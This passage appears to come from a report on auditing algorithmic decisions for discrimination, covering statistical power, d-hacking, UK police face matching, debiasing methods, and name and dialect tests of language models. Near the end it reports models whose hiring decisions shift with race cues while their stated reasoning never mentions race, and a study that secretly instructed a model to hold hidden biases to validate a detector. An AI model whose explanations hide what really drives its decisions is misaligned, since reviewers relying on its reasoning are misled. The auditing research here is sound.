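The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Smaller gaps require many more people. Detecting a difference between 30% and 27% takes about 3,550 people in each group.

If a group makes up 2% of applicants, an employer needs about 43,000 applications to find 855 members. If the employer compares the group with all the other applicants, about 410 members are enough, because the rate for such a large comparison group hardly varies by chance. Finding 410 members still takes around 20,000 applications.

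The false discovery rate uses only the people the model flags. At a selection rate of 23%, a tester needs a sample of more than 3,700 people to get 855 who are flagged.

A tester can reduce these numbers by including more people from small groups, since a test does not have to mirror the population to compare rates within each group. An employer could also combine several years of applications if the job and the applicants have not changed much. If neither is possible, the employer should report the result for a small group as unknown, not as a pass, because the margin of error is too wide.

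### Combined groups

A model can treat women fairly on average, and an ethnic minority fairly on average, while disadvantaging women from that minority. Testing every combination of characteristics quickly becomes unmanageable. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status (yes or no) make 80 combinations. Even if all were equally common, a tester would need 68,400 people to have 855 in each.

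The combinations are never equally common. An ethnic group that makes up 2% of applicants divides into 16 of them. Among 43,000 applicants, those 16 combinations would contain an average of 54 people each, and the ones with disabled people would usually contain far fewer.

As with the search for pairs of features, running many tests produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% risk of one, 80 comparisons produce four on average. The simplest protection is to divide the 5% by 80, but the tester then needs almost 2,000 people in each group instead of 855 to keep the same power.

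A single overall figure can't replace results for each group, because an average can hide a badly treated subgroup. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) found a similar problem when comparing datasets rather than a model's decisions. It compared data from pairs of US states, such as Hawaii with Maine and Mississippi with New Hampshire. Several standard measures of overall distance were between 0.15 and 0.2 for both pairs, but the difference for the combined subgroup that differed most was about 0.7 in one pair and 0.3 in the other.

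A reasonable plan is to test each characteristic separately with enough people, then add the few combinations that raised concern in the data review, such as young mothers with poor Dutch in Rotterdam.

### Choosing a favourable test

A small test can also make a biased model look fair by luck, and anyone who runs several tests can pick the most favorable result. If the model that selects 30% of men and 24% of women is tested on 200 of each, there is a 13% chance that the test will show women less than 1 point behind, or even ahead. If the developer runs ten such tests on different people, the chance that at least one looks this good is 75%.

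Black and colleagues call this d-hacking, short for discrimination-hacking, and stress that it can happen without bad intentions. They demonstrated it with mortgage applications from the Boston area. They randomly divided the data into training and test cases ten times, each time training four types of model with software meant to reduce the gap between men's and women's selection rates. The last column of the table shows the one division on which logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features, had its smallest gap.

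| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on the chosen division |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression's average gap was about twice that of the other three models, yet it looked like the fairest of the four on the chosen division. On a set of German credit records, its average gap was again the largest (9.2%), although the other models' gaps were nearly as large. On its best division, its gap was 0.8%.

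Some of this instability is due to chance. The German dataset has only 1,000 records, so any one test set contains few women, and a tester who calculated a margin of error would have known not to trust the 0.8%. The Boston averages suggest a real difference between the models, which a developer with a single test set could easily have missed.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained and tested the models on applications from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them to a more rural part of the region. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7% to 30.6%, but its accuracy also rose, from 82% to 92%. A lender that monitored only accuracy would have thought the model was doing better. The random forest had the smallest gap in Suffolk County (1.0%), but the support vector machine had the smallest in the new area (2.7%). A company could exploit such a distribution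 shift by testing its model only where it performs well.

Black and colleagues recommend several safeguards:

- Developers should repeat the test on several divisions of the data and report margins of error, as they already do for accuracy.
- They should state in advance how they will test, and keep a record of every analysis they ran before choosing the final one.
- Vendors who sell to many customers should provide a simple tool with which each customer can test the model on its own data.
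- Regulators could run the model on a set of cases that the developer has not seen, and change the set regularly so that developers can't gradually adapt to it.

The second safeguard takes little effort, but an outsider can't easily verify it, because a developer can explore the data first and write the plan afterwards. A regulator's hidden test is much harder to manipulate. Black and colleagues also point out that US courts have long required people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is not due to chance. They argue that companies should have to meet a similar standard when they say their models are fair.

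*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, a later paper, describes a model trained to predict applicants' first-year grades that appeared to predict their race better than their grades. The paper warns against drawing conclusions from a comparison of raw figures alone, because people tend to underestimate how much such figures vary by chance in small samples. It proposes a formal statistical test instead. The test protects against overinterpreting a single result, but not against a developer who runs it many times and reports only one of the results.

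### A biased police system and its replacement

British police can compare a photo of an unknown suspect, such as a security camera image, with about 19 million photos taken at police stations. The software returns the most similar faces above a chosen threshold, and trained staff check them. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database. They have used the current algorithm, made by Cognitec, since an upgrade in 2021.

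The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested this algorithm while it was in use, and tested its replacement before police received it. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the first test, which used photos of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Of these, 111 were Black, whereas a random sample of 401 people from England and Wales would have included about 16. The researchers searched for the volunteers among roughly 180,000 police photos, divided equally between Asian, Black and White men and women.

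In some searches, the volunteer's own photo was not in the database, so any match was false. In others, the photo was there and the algorithm should have found it. The table shows how often the algorithm returned a false match at a threshold of 0.8, and how often it found the right person at the stricter threshold of 0.9.

| Group | False matches at 0.8 | Right person found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
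| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

Testing by sex and ethnicity separately would have hidden the worst result. The false match rate was 3.8% for all women and 5.5% for all Black volunteers. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches in every group, but the algorithm then found Black people less often than White or Asian people.

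The difference in false matches between Black and White volunteers is too large to be chance. Its exact size is less certain because there were only 60 Black women, and the margin of error puts their false match rate anywhere between about 5% and 15%. Adding more women would narrow that range more than adding photos of the same women, because someone who resembles a stranger in one photo will probably do so in the next. The evidence for an overall difference between women and men is weaker. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 2.5% of the time, which is not very unusual when a test makes a dozen such comparisons.

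NPL also examined how the choice of suspects affects who is falsely matched. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches and White men 4%. When the researchers weighted the searches to match police arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and White men's rose to 29%. The choice of whom to search for can therefore affect who is falsely matched more than the algorithm's own bias does.

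Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias from an NPL review in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Its documents, as the journalists describe them, do not show how many of the lost leads were correct, so they are not enough to judge how much the higher threshold harmed investigations.

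The Home Office published the results in December 2025 and said that the bias occurred "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use, but the Home Office did say that the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of searches at the police setting. In NPL's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where false matches were common for Black women. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had not known about the bias. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Essex Police, by contrast, paused its use of live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

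The National Physical Laboratory tested the replacement algorithm, made by Idemia, before police began using it. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 (Idemia uses a different scale), the algorithm found the right person every time and returned no false matches. Outside that range, results differed between groups. At a threshold of 7727, for example, it found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) says that officials will use these results to choose the threshold and will monitor the system in use.

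The Home Office now describes the new algorithm as "without bias", a stronger claim than the test supports. The volunteers' photos were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many images from security cameras. The test database was about a hundredth the size of the real one, and a larger database contains more lookalikes. Even with no false matches among 60 Black women tested, the rate for Black women in general could be as high as about 5%. Under NPL's definition, a system can count as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, which is easier to achieve when a test includes fewer people.

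Police were still using the old algorithm in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that police inspectors found it was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead to check. As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. The Home Office says in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces can start using the replacement in 2027. The government also plans to require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and to create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

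## Correcting the model or choosing a less discriminatory one

The Home Office dealt with its biased face-matching algorithm by ordering a different one. An organisation that trains its own model has more options. It can give some past cases more weight, change what the training program optimises, move the threshold that turns scores into decisions, or train many models and pick a better one. Before trying these, it should check that the label, the outcome the model is trained to predict, matches its goal. If a hospital wants to help its sickest patients but its model predicts spending, changing the label works better than adjusting the predictions afterwards.

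### Reweighting past cases

Reweighting makes some past cases count for more during training and others for less, without altering any record. Each case receives the weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Suppose 30% of a welfare office's past cases concern members of a minority, and half of all cases have the label "worth investigating". If group and label were unrelated, minority cases with that label would make up 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of all cases. They actually make up 21%, so each gets a weight of 0.15/0.21, or about 0.71.

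| Past cases | Actual share | Share if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, worth investigating | 21% | 15% | 0.71 |
| Minority, not worth investigating | 9% | 15% | 1.67 |
| Others, worth investigating | 29% | 35% | 1.21 |
| Others, not worth investigating | 41% | 35% | 0.85 |

The training program multiplies the model's error on each case by that case's weight. In the original file, 70% of minority cases and 41% of the others have the label. After weighting, the share is half in each group. Group membership alone then no longer predicts the label, which removes one reason the model might reconstruct membership.

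Reweighting does not change the features, however. Suppose the model's only feature is whether an application arrived late. In the minority group, 60% of applicants with the label and 40% of those without it applied late. For everyone else, the figures were 30% and 10%. A model trained on the original data gives late applicants a score of 73% and punctual ones 40%. After reweighting, the scores are 67% and 43%. With a threshold of 50%, both models flag the same people, the late applicants, who make up 54% of the minority and 18% of everyone else.

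Reweighting also cannot show whether the original difference was real. The new scores may be closer to the truth if biased investigators caused the difference, but they will understate the minority's risk if its applications really did contain more errors. Either way, an applicant whom an investigator wrongly recorded as a problem keeps that label. Amsterdam still had to test its welfare model after reweighting.

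### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. Constrained training also penalises the gap between groups:

quantity to minimise = prediction error + η × gap

The developer chooses η (eta). Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, and raising it narrows the gap but reduces accuracy. Training requires data on each person's group membership, but using the finished model does not.

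*MIFair* (2026) presents a version that handles several characteristics at once. In a test with more than two possible outcomes, the strongest penalty reduced its measure of unequal selection rates by 96%, while accuracy fell by at most 9.1%. A smaller η reduces accuracy less but leaves more of the gap. The method worked less well for small subgroups, particularly non-White ones, because there were too few records to estimate their rates reliably. It may therefore help people less when an organisation has little data about them.

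Some constrained methods produce a set of models and pick one at random for each decision. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) point out in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* that a rejected applicant could then keep applying until a more favourable model was picked.

Many US lenders avoid constrained training because their lawyers fear that any use of race in building a model counts as disparate treatment. Black and colleagues disagree with this reading of the law, but in their interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* they found that many lenders do not let the people who build a model see group data. At some, the builders are not even allowed to see the test results. One engineer said builders were told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. One lender gives its builders an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they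 can run it, because it fears that 150 attempts would amount to using the group data indirectly.

### Moving the threshold

Changing a threshold requires no retraining. Suppose a lender earns €1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses €3,000 on one that is not. It breaks even on applicants with a 75% chance of repaying, so that is its most profitable threshold. To approve more members of a disadvantaged group, it could accept them at 70%. On average, a loan to someone exactly at the new threshold would bring in:

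0.70 × €1,000 − 0.30 × €3,000 = −€200

If the scores underestimate how reliably the group repays, as in the earlier example of a credit score that ignored some loans, the lower threshold may cost nothing or even raise profits.

The risk of direct discrimination is harder to avoid. The lender would have to know each applicant's group when deciding, and would refuse someone with a 72% chance of repaying while accepting a member of the favoured group with a 70% chance.

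Moving a shared threshold avoids this, but it can either narrow or widen the gap. A stricter threshold reduced bias in the British police searches, but Gillis and colleagues note that lending models typically show larger disparities when lenders tighten their approval thresholds.

### Picking from many equally accurate models

An organisation can also compare finished models and use group data only to choose among them. Underspecification makes this possible because it gives the developer many models of about equal accuracy.

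Suppose five men and five women apply for a loan, and three of each would repay. One model approves all three men who would repay but only one of the three women who would. A second approves two from each group. Both models wrongly refuse two people and approve nobody who would default, so both are 80% accurate, but only the second approves equal numbers of men and women.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) argues that companies should have to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before using a model with a disparate impact, because such alternatives almost always exist. Developers already try many versions of a model to find the most accurate one, so measuring the disparity between groups in each adds little work. They can vary the features, the training settings or the outcome the model predicts. Using data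 they already had, researchers studying US tax audits reduced disparities by predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was any fraud.

Most lenders search far less widely. In the interview study, the usual method was to remove one feature at a time and retrain. An engineer called this "an old school method" that no longer works. Only a few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the least discriminatory one whose performance was within 1% to 2% of the best.

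The lender Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black than White applicants. It then tried different combinations of features and training settings and found several models with smaller approval gaps. Their performance was within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own measure. Upstart rejected the monitor's approach, arguing that the alternative would reduce its models' accuracy too much. The work took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

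### Proving that an alternative exists, or that none does

A search can miss a less discriminatory model even when one exists. Gillis and colleagues developed a method that can determine whether one exists among linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The method searches for the weights that give the smallest gap between groups without refusing a larger share of good borrowers, or approving a larger share of bad ones, than the current model does.

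The software searches the possible models systematically and discards whole families once it can show that none would beat the best model found so far. It tracks the smallest gap found and a lower limit on the gap for any linear model, and the search is complete when the two are equal. If no model satisfies the conditions, or the best one barely improves on the current model, the lender has evidence that no useful alternative exists, though only among linear models with those features on that dataset.

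Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three public datasets and found a less discriminatory alternative in every one. In 14 audits, the software proved within an hour that the alternative was the best possible. In one audit, the current model's refusal rates for good borrowers differed by 13.9 percentage points between people with thin credit files and everyone else. (A thin file is not a protected characteristic, but lenders use it as a stand-in for several.) The alternative reduced this gap to 3.3 points. It also refused fewer good borrowers overall (50.9% instead of 52.3%) and approved fewer bad ones (8.6% instead of 9.6%).

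These figures make the alternative look better than it is, because they come from the same records the software used to find it. On separate test data, the gains held in 15 of the 18 audits. The search had only about 200 records from the German credit data, with 56 features each. In five of the six audits on those data, the new model refused no good borrowers, a result that should not be expected with new applicants.

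### How far a search can go

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines objections a company might raise to a duty to search for less discriminatory models, including that accuracy conflicts with equal selection rates. Suppose two groups have 500 loan applicants each, with 300 good borrowers in the first and 200 in the second. A perfect model approves only the good borrowers, so the groups' approval rates differ by 20 points. Refusing 100 good borrowers from the first group would close the gap and leave the model 90% accurate. Any model that is at most 90% accurate therefore has a possible alternative that is at least as accurate and approves equal shares. The conflict is unavoidable only above 90% accuracy, which few models of human behaviour reach. But the alternative may depend on knowing in advance who will repay, so the proof does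 not guarantee that a developer can find it.

A company might also object that the search is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They also show that someone with full information about the population could efficiently get as close to the best model as they liked. The objection therefore fails if the law requires only alternatives that are better by some minimum amount.

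They then tested a simple search. They retrained a model up to 100 times, on random resamples of the data or with new seeds, picked the version with the smallest gap on one set of records, and tested that version on another. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100 models on the Adult census data. Utility is a score that adds points for correct selections and deducts points for wrong ones.

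| Type of model | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility (points) | How often the choice was the best of the 100 on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 | −1.1 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |

On the small German dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no significant reduction. It picked the best model between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, about as often as choosing at random. These results support a duty to search, but they don't show that a search will usually remove most of a gap.

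A company that searches honestly will often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, so courts should treat such a rejection as only weak evidence of bad faith. Someone who sees the records afterwards can always construct a rule that looks better on them. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that courts should ask how an alternative could reasonably have been expected to perform on new people.

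A company also needs to know when to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, provide a rule. It multiplies the smallest gap found so far by an upper limit on the probability that the next model will beat it. After t models, with 95% confidence, that limit is:

1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

For 101 models, this is about 7.3%. If the smallest gap so far is 8 points, one more model can be expected to reduce it by at most 0.6 points. After 1,001 models, that limit falls to 0.08 points. The company stops when the possible gain is no longer worth the cost of training. The rule is cautious because it assumes any better model might have no gap. In the experiments, the actual gain from each further model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models.

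Hays and colleagues trained about 4 million small models for an estimated $165 in computing costs. Gaps between groups often varied by about 20 points from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 points. A lender would probably have less choice because it has only one dataset, while these models came from 45 different samples of 3,000 people. A lender's dataset is also usually much larger, and larger datasets tend to produce more similar models.

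The rule also covers only one training procedure. If retraining no longer helps, different features or another type of model still might. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends searching across model types as well as within one and uses mortgage lending as its example.

### Gains that disappear and groups that lose

With each of these methods, the developer chooses which measure to improve and for which groups. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) warns that equal rates for each characteristic can hide bias against combinations of them. Suppose a hiring model selects 20% of minority women, 40% of majority women, 40% of minority men and 20% of majority men. If the four groups are equally large, the model selects 30% of women and 30% of men, and also 30% of minority applicants and 30% of majority applicants. A developer who had corrected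 the model for sex and ethnicity separately would see no gap, although it selects minority women at half the rate of majority women.

Correcting for one group can also harm another directly. If an employer has 100 interview places and a correction gives ten more to women, ten men lose theirs, and those men may be mostly older or from a minority. Lenders have to monitor many groups, and some people whom Black and colleagues interviewed called the difficulty of reducing every gap at once a "train-crash" problem.

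Recent experiments confirm that results depend heavily on the setting. *FairSelect* (2026) tested corrections alone and in combination on synthetic and clinical data. Combinations generally narrowed gaps more than single methods, and some did so without losing performance, but the effects varied so much that the paper recommends testing each combination before deployment. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that combinations that helped on some image datasets did not bring a similar benefit on HAM10000, a collection of skin images. It also found that carefully tuning ordinary training settings could greatly reduce gaps between groups defined by both race and age, at similar accuracy. Developers should try tuning first because it is simpler than most corrections.

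A gain can also vanish when the population changes. In another of the *D-Hacking* experiments, Black and colleagues trained the same four types of model, with the same gap-reducing software, on income data from California and applied them to people in Tennessee. The gap between men and women widened for all four models. The support vector machine had the smallest gap in California, at 3.3%, but its gap in Tennessee was 11.5%.

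After any correction, the developer has to repeat the whole group-by-group test, including for the groups the correction was not meant to help. The test must use held-out cases that played no part in choosing the model. Otherwise, the developer will mistake a lucky result for an improvement, as the German credit audits show.

### Who must search, and how much accuracy to give up

In US employment law, the claimant normally has to identify the less discriminatory alternative. Black, Koepke and colleagues want the company to show that it searched for one, because the company has the data, software and staff. They cite in support early court decisions that required employers to prove there was no acceptable alternative, and federal guidelines from 1978 under which employers should look for less discriminatory alternatives. They would still let a claimant put forward a model the company had missed.

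Frank Fagan disagrees in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*. He doubts that companies could be motivated or trusted to carry out a costly search against their own interests, and would leave the burden with claimants as long as they can get the test data. The lender interviews give his doubts some support. One engineer said that many institutions want "a credible performance" of a search to show the regulator. But the Upstart case shows how slow an outside search can be even when the company cooperates. The two proposals are compatible, since a company could be required both to search and to release enough data for others to check. The method of Gillis and colleagues makes such a check easier because it needs only suitable records and the current model's overall error rates.

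The law is unclear on how much accuracy a company must give up to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Some US courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". The US housing department said in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs", then said in 2023 that some increase in cost does not rule an alternative out. Black, Koepke and colleagues do not think the law requires equal accuracy, but they assume it in their argument to show that alternatives exist even under the strictest standard.

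At lenders, business executives usually make the decision. Some companies accept no loss of performance. One participant complained of modellers who treat a change of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful, although no realistic test could distinguish it from chance. Another pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. A lender that tolerates such a decline for convenience will struggle to explain why it cannot accept a similar loss to reduce discrimination.

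The Upstart monitor treated two models as equivalent if the difference between them lay within the margin of uncertainty. This is a sensible minimum, but oddly, a company with less data would have a wider margin and so have to accept a larger loss. A company could instead set and record a monetary limit on that loss before the search begins. Executives would then have to decide how much a smaller disparity between groups is worth before they know which model they would prefer.

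## Looking for correlations nobody thought to test

Comparing results by group reveals gaps only between groups that someone has listed and can identify. With a language model, a tester can also look for the cues that affect its decisions by writing test applications, changing one detail, and seeing whether the decision changes.

### Changing only the name

A matched-pair test gives a model two cases that differ only in a cue to a protected characteristic. The method comes from experiments on human employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

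Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated this kind of experiment with 14 language models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for about 6,000 real US job advertisements. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender but different names. Each model received one profile at a time and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview.

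Only pairs with different answers provide evidence about the names. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers for 1,396 pairs. It accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 of them and only the Black-named applicant in 443, so the gap in acceptance rates was:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

If the names had made no difference, the two kinds of split pair would have been about equally common. The probability that chance alone would produce an imbalance this large is practically zero according to McNemar's test, the usual check for paired data.

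A matched-pair test requires no records of real applicants' ethnicity or later job performance, and the tester can write as many pairs as needed for even the smallest group. But finding no difference within the pairs shows only that one cue did not affect one kind of decision.

The format of the test also affects the result. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, had nine open models (models anyone can download) choose the better of two CVs. When they forbade ties, the models mostly chose whichever CV came first, and a comparison with Anglo applicants gave a selection ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths limit. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. An employer should test a model in the same format it plans to use, such as rating one applicant at a time.

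### Cues other than names

A model may miss the demographic cue in a name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 identified users as Black in 99.3% of cases when they said they were, but in 8.6% to 35.6% of cases when the only cue was a name and 9.7% when it was dialect.

Removing names does not remove every cue either. Chen and Xiao also wrote 620 CVs that all listed English as the only language and differed only in a passage about community activities and interests. The models identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time on average. They always succeeded with the most explicit passages, but their success rate with the subtlest ones ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. Despite the passages' high proxy capacity, the models hardly used them as proxies when scoring the CVs for a job. Any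 common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100.

Career history is harder to test because changing it also changes the applicant's qualifications. If a tester adds a two-year break for childcare, the applicant has two years less experience, so a lower rating does not prove that the model reacted to sex. A fairer comparison is a CV with an equally long break for another reason, such as travel.

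Tests of dialect have produced the most striking results. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method in which linguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. They gave 12 models texts in African American English or standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy", and asked about the speaker. The texts never mentioned race.

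When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 produced adjectives such as "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". Its top adjectives for speakers of African American English included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". In hypothetical decisions, the models gave speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs and more often chose the death penalty for those convicted of murder. Training with human feedback, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly, had improved the models' stated opinions without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

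Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 were more likely to call a person hireable when the text contained a Black name instead of a White one, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. When the same self-introduction appeared in African American English, all 19 were less likely to call its author hireable, by an average of 30.5 points. An employer that tested only names would conclude that these models slightly favoured Black applicants.

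Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias easiest to detect and left the less visible one. Training data may also contribute. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

The 30.5-point figure comes from 15 pairs of short texts into which Törnberg systematically inserted features of the dialect, and few people write a CV that way, so the figure does not predict what would happen to real applicants. The risk is greater when a model assesses chat messages or transcripts of spoken interviews. It may also be greater when a model compares applicants directly, since *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found a larger bias when models were given tweets in both dialects together. An employer might argue that a job requires standard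 English, but would have to justify that requirement for the particular job.

### Bias that appears only in realistic settings

Most matched-pair tests use short, plain instructions, whereas a real employer describes the company and how selective it is. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this difference matters. They varied the names on 111 real information technology CVs to indicate race and gender, and always told the model not to discriminate. With simple instructions, four open models had racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less in the share of applicants they would interview.

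The researchers then added a real company's name, location and public description. With Meta's description, the gap for one of the four, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points. These figures are averages over four anti-bias instructions, and the gap reached 15 points with some individual instructions.

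Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every gap favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the praise of diversity from Meta's description, which had seemed a likely cause. An employer that rejects someone because of a White or male name is discriminating directly, whatever the cause of the gap.

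College affiliations also triggered a preference. When the researchers replaced the names with a line about a college alumni network, open models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed any of this. The researchers found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning, even for 63 CVs where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic cue.

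Newer models may have smaller gaps. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, loans and emergency medical care to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups showed a significant difference. But the study used minimal instructions, under which the 2025 models had also looked fair. An employer would learn more by repeating the test with the full instructions it intends to use.

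### Removing a characteristic inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to correct the bias inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. The intervention works as follows:

1. Run the model on many short invented cases that differ in the person's race, and record the activations at each layer.
2. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. After adjusting for how much each number normally varies, this gives a direction, u, that separates the groups.
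3. Calculate where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model processes a real application, move its activations, v, to that midpoint:

new activations = v − (v·u − b)u

v·u is the position of v along the direction. If the two groups' averages lie at 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4. An application at 5.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at 2.5 moves up by 1.5, so both end at 4 and the later calculations cannot distinguish them along this direction. The researchers did the same for gender. The method does not require anyone to know a real applicant's group.

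It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1 point. It also reduced the college effect, even though the researchers had derived the directions from texts that never mentioned those colleges. This is good evidence that the colleges influenced decisions partly because of what they implied about race. A developer can therefore weaken the effect of cues nobody has listed, as long as the model represents them along the same direction.

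The intervention lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. It also requires a developer to change the model's internal calculations. Employers that use a commercial model over the internet usually cannot do this. Someone still has to name the characteristic, and Karvonen and Marks covered only Black and White applicants and men and women. They did not test dialect.

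### Having a model propose the cues

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of cues. Their program searches for biases that a model does not mention in its reasoning:

1. It sorts the available cases into ten clusters of similar texts and selects three from each.
2. A language model reads these 30 cases and proposes details that could sway a biased evaluator. It does not see the decisions of the model under test.
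3. Another model writes two versions of each test case for every proposed cue, one with the cue and one without it or with its opposite.
4. A third model checks whether the versions differ in anything else. This check eliminated 42% of the proposed cues.
5. The model under test decides on both versions, starting with about 200 cases and doubling the number at each stage. The program uses McNemar's test to compare the decisions and stops early if the result is already clear or has become very unlikely to reach significance.
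6. The program discards any cue that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the relevant answers.

The researchers applied the method to seven models, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They reported 52 biases, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities.

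It also found cues that earlier studies using the same CVs had not tested. One model, QwQ-32B, was 4 points more likely to interview applicants who knew Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. Three models approved more loans when the application was in flawless English than when it contained grammatical mistakes, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. Two approved more when the tone was formal. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, refused a holiday loan to someone with an income of $197,930 who wrote casually, then approved it when the same request was worded formally. If immigrants make more mistakes in English, a model that favors flawless English could disadvantage them even when nothing in the application indicates their origin, and a lender would struggle to justify that when the finances are identical.

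To check the program, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise 20 characteristics. The program detected 34 of the 40 planted biases and identified the direction correctly each time.

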